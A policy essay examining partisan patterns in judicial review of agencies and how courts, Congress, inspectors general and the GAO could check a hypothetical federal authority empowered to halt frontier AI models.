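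The gap grew when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. Democratic appointees on such panels were 31.5 points more likely to uphold a liberal decision than a conservative one, and Republican appointees were more than 40 points more likely to uphold a conservative decision than a liberal one. Miles and Sunstein warned that the exact sizes of these gaps rest on few cases. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles 2009) reported the same pattern in arbitrary-and-capricious review, so a statute that delegates the choice to an agency does not remove the pattern.

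Nearly all of those cases applied Chevron, so there were few others to compare them with. In *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), Barnett, Boyd and Walker studied a much larger sample of 1,613 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. They found that Chevron considerably reduced the influence of politics but did not end it.

| | Without Chevron | With Chevron |
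|---|---|---|
| Most liberal panels upheld a conservative reading | 18% | 51% |
| Most conservative panels upheld a liberal reading | 18% | 66% |
| Largest gap between liberal and conservative panels, conservative readings | 36 points | 23 points |
| Largest gap between liberal and conservative panels, liberal readings | 63 points | 25 points |

Barnett and colleagues predicted that ending Chevron could make rulings more partisan and less uniform across the country, and Kagan cited their study in her dissent. The table probably overstates Chevron's effect, because the judges themselves decided whether the doctrine applied, and a panel that disliked an agency's reading could look for a reason not to use it. The study is still the best evidence for the critics, because it suggests that judges who stop deferring rely in large part on their own politics.

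Other researchers see a smaller problem. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) write that most studies outside the Supreme Court find that judges' politics have only a modest effect on results. They also argue that the effect depends on who holds the White House, because an administration whose policies conflict with the statutes will lose more often, and its losses can look like judicial bias. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) found a moderate gap in cases since March 2021, with the labour board winning 81 percent of the time before panels with a Democratic-appointed majority and 70 percent before panels with a Republican-appointed one.

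The gaps are much wider in disputes over President Trump's own policies. *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* count of appeals court votes in 2025, in which his appointees voted for his policies 92 percent of the time, other Republican appointees 68 percent, and Democratic appointees 27 percent. In the trial courts, according to Above the Law's *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026), the administration won 69 percent of cases before Trump's appointees, 38.6 percent before Democratic appointees, and only 21 percent before other Republican appointees.

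These groups of judges did not hear comparable cases, because plaintiffs choose where to sue and the government chooses which defeats to appeal. The difference between Trump's appointees and other Republican appointees is smaller in ordinary cases. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (2026), which covers all published appeals court opinions, found that panels with Trump appointees did not reach more conservative results than panels with other Republican appointees, although Trump's appointees cast more conservative votes.

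A halt of a leading AI model would attract as much attention as the cases in the *Times* count, particularly if the president had publicly demanded it. It is harder to guess which judges would favour the halt. AI regulation has sponsors in both parties, and the company that challenged the government in 2026 was fighting a Republican administration. The two D.C. Circuit judges who sided with the Pentagon were Trump appointees, while Judge Henderson, who dissented, was an appointee of the first President Bush. Judge Lin in San Francisco was a Biden appointee. This split fits the pattern in the *Times* count, but four judges are too few to show much.

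### Choosing a judge

When judges differ this much, plaintiffs benefit from choosing their judge. The doctors who challenged the mifepristone rules sued in Amarillo, Texas, where a single judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, heard nearly all the civil cases. In April 2023 he suspended the FDA's approval of the drug. The correction had to come from the Supreme Court, which kept the drug on the market during the appeal and later found that the doctors had no standing. In March 2024 the judiciary's governing body recommended that courts assign lawsuits like this one at random across a whole district. The federal trial court that covers Amarillo declined to change its practice.

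AI companies could be just as selective about where they challenge a testing threshold. Congress could stop this by sending every case to the D.C. Circuit, as it did for some Pentagon exclusions, but the result would still depend on which three judges were assigned the case. On a court with six appointees of one party and five of the other, all three judges on a random panel are appointees of the same party about 18 percent of the time. Miles and Sunstein found the largest gaps on such panels. The full court can rehear a case, as Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to do, but that adds months.

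### Blocking, setting policy and compelling action

The phrase "power grab" conflates a court's powers to block a decision, set policy for future cases, and compel an agency to act. How much of each power a court gains depends on the statutes Congress writes.

| Wording or design | Power to block | Power to set policy | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable risk", with the choice left to the authority | Yes, but the authority can often try again | Little | Little |
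| "Dangerous", with no definition | Yes | Considerable, because the judge's definition binds later cases | Little |
| A proportionality test | Yes, and better reasons may not save the halt | Considerable, because the judge weighs the harms | Little |
| Prior court approval | The most, because no halt begins without the judge | Depends on how precisely the statute defines the danger | None |
| "Shall" suspend above a fixed test score | Only if the authority misapplied the test | Little | Yes, if somebody has standing |

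When a court blocks an agency's decision, the block is often temporary. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) tracked decisions that appeals courts sent back to agencies in the 1980s. Challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of them, so in most cases the agency ended up with roughly its original decision. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies still achieved their main goals about four times in five. Judges who fault an agency's reasoning therefore seldom dictate its policy, though they do delay it.

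Delay does more harm with AI than it did with benzene, which stayed the same while the workplace safety agency repaired its rule. If a court cancels a halt and the authority takes a year to repair its reasons, the company will have sold the model for a year and perhaps published its weights. In practice, a court that blocks a halt often allows the model's release. Even a judge with no opinion about AI would affect how much risk the public faces, and would mostly increase it, because halted companies bring most of the lawsuits.

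Kagan fears that judges will gain the power to set policy. That shift is clearest when a court rules on what a statute means, because the authority cannot get around a judge's definition of "dangerous" by justifying its decision better.

Judges use their power to compel agencies to act less than any other, though it is the power that people worried about a passive regulator would most like them to have. When the D.C. Circuit ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its Yucca Mountain review, it did not tell the commission what to conclude. A similar order would stop an AGI authority from ignoring a problem but leave the decision to the authority, which seems a modest transfer of power for what it achieves.

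### What changes when the president controls the regulator

*Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of most regulators, so the argument so far is out of date in treating the agency as a body of experts. An official who expects to be fired over an unwelcome test result may not report it, and a judge who defers to the agency may then be deferring to the White House. If courts reviewed an AGI authority less strictly, the power they gave up would go to the president rather than to an independent panel of scientists.

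*Slaughter* therefore strengthens Kagan's point about accountability, which now covers nearly every regulator because voters can blame the president for what the agency does. It weakens her point about expertise, because the experts keep their influence only as long as the president wants them to. Desai's reading of *Loper Bright* also becomes more attractive. He notes that judges in Poland, Hungary and Mexico have come under pressure from strong executives, and that many Americans fear the same in the United States.

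Justice Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote separately. He wrote that Congress gave independent commissions vast powers to make rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president would not control them. Those powers still exist, he wrote, and "they have just been reassigned to the President." He acknowledged that Congress has also given broad powers to ordinary departments, so it might have done the same for the commissions without any promise of independence, but he thought "very possibly not".

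He worried most about the powers in combination. A business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution for an offence that a third has just created. AI companies have some reason to take this seriously. In 2026 the administration excluded Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains and, about three months later, restricted its newest models through export controls. The same president controlled both departments, though nobody has shown that the two decisions were connected.

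Congress may not be able to take such powers back. It can grant a power by simple majorities (218 votes in a full House and 51 in the Senate), though a Senate minority can often require 60. A president who likes the power will veto a bill to remove it, and overriding the veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect". The Congressional Research Service lists ways around it, such as breaking up an agency or distributing its powers among other agencies, but a president could veto those bills too.

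The ratchet also weakens the claim that Congress can always overrule the judges. The president will probably sign a bill correcting a court that read an AI statute too narrowly, but has strong reason to veto one correcting a court that read it too broadly. For example, a bill to narrow the D.C. Circuit's wide definition of a supply chain risk would need the signature of the president whose administration won the case. Judicial mistakes in the president's favour are therefore likely to last longer, so judges have a reason to be stricter when a president claims a power than when a president disclaims one.

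Gorsuch's remedy is for the Court to be firmer in enforcing the limits on delegation, the major questions doctrine and the right to a jury trial. Enforcing the jury right would move some power to ordinary citizens. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove fraud to a jury before it can collect penalties, and an AGI authority that fined developers in its own hearings might face the same objection. In *Justice Gorsuch charts the path to “return, all the way”*, the Pacific Legal Foundation welcomes his programme as the next step after *Slaughter*.

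Critics say judges are taking more power for themselves. Balls and Strikes complains that *Slaughter* removes Congress's check on the president but keeps the Court's. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* (2026) objects that Gorsuch would subject "the most politically responsive branch of government to the least".

Gorsuch is persuasive about the danger, but his remedy suits AI badly. A ruling that Congress delegated too much would end the power to halt models, even where everyone saw the need, and Congress could not reverse the ruling with an ordinary statute. Reviewing each halt is narrower, since courts can stop a president from punishing one company and still leave the authority able to act against another. Gorsuch also wrote alone, and the Court rejected a delegation challenge six to three in 2025.

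### Checks that need no lawsuit

Some other checks work even when nobody has standing to sue. They are weaker than a court order, so they should supplement judicial review and cannot replace it.

Of these options, only an expiry date reverses Gorsuch's ratchet, in which a president can veto any bill that takes back delegated power. If the power to halt models lapses every five years, a president who wants to keep it needs both houses to pass a bill and can't preserve it with a veto. Congress could then demand changes in exchange for renewal. The statute could let halts already in force continue for another year if a deadlocked Congress missed the deadline.

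Inspectors general audit federal agencies from the inside and report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can ask why the authority approved a model, a question courts will rarely reach. But the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September a judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

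The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, is better protected. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. This arrangement should survive *Slaughter*, because the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions. The office could compare the authority's test results with its decisions and report any model that the authority had allowed against its staff's advice. The office could not order a halt, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

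Congress could also require the authority to publish its reasons for every approval, halt and refusal to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. Just Security goes further and proposes giving some of the president's powers to an agency so that courts could review how it used them. For AI, that would mean giving the authority, rather than the president, the power to order a halt.

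Published reasons let outside researchers check the tests and let voters see whom the president has spared. The withheld surveillance court opinion suggests that a deadline alone is not enough to make the government publish them, so the statute should attach a consequence to failing to publish. For example, an approval could take effect only on the day the authority publishes its reasons, which would give the company waiting to sell the model a strong interest in their publication.
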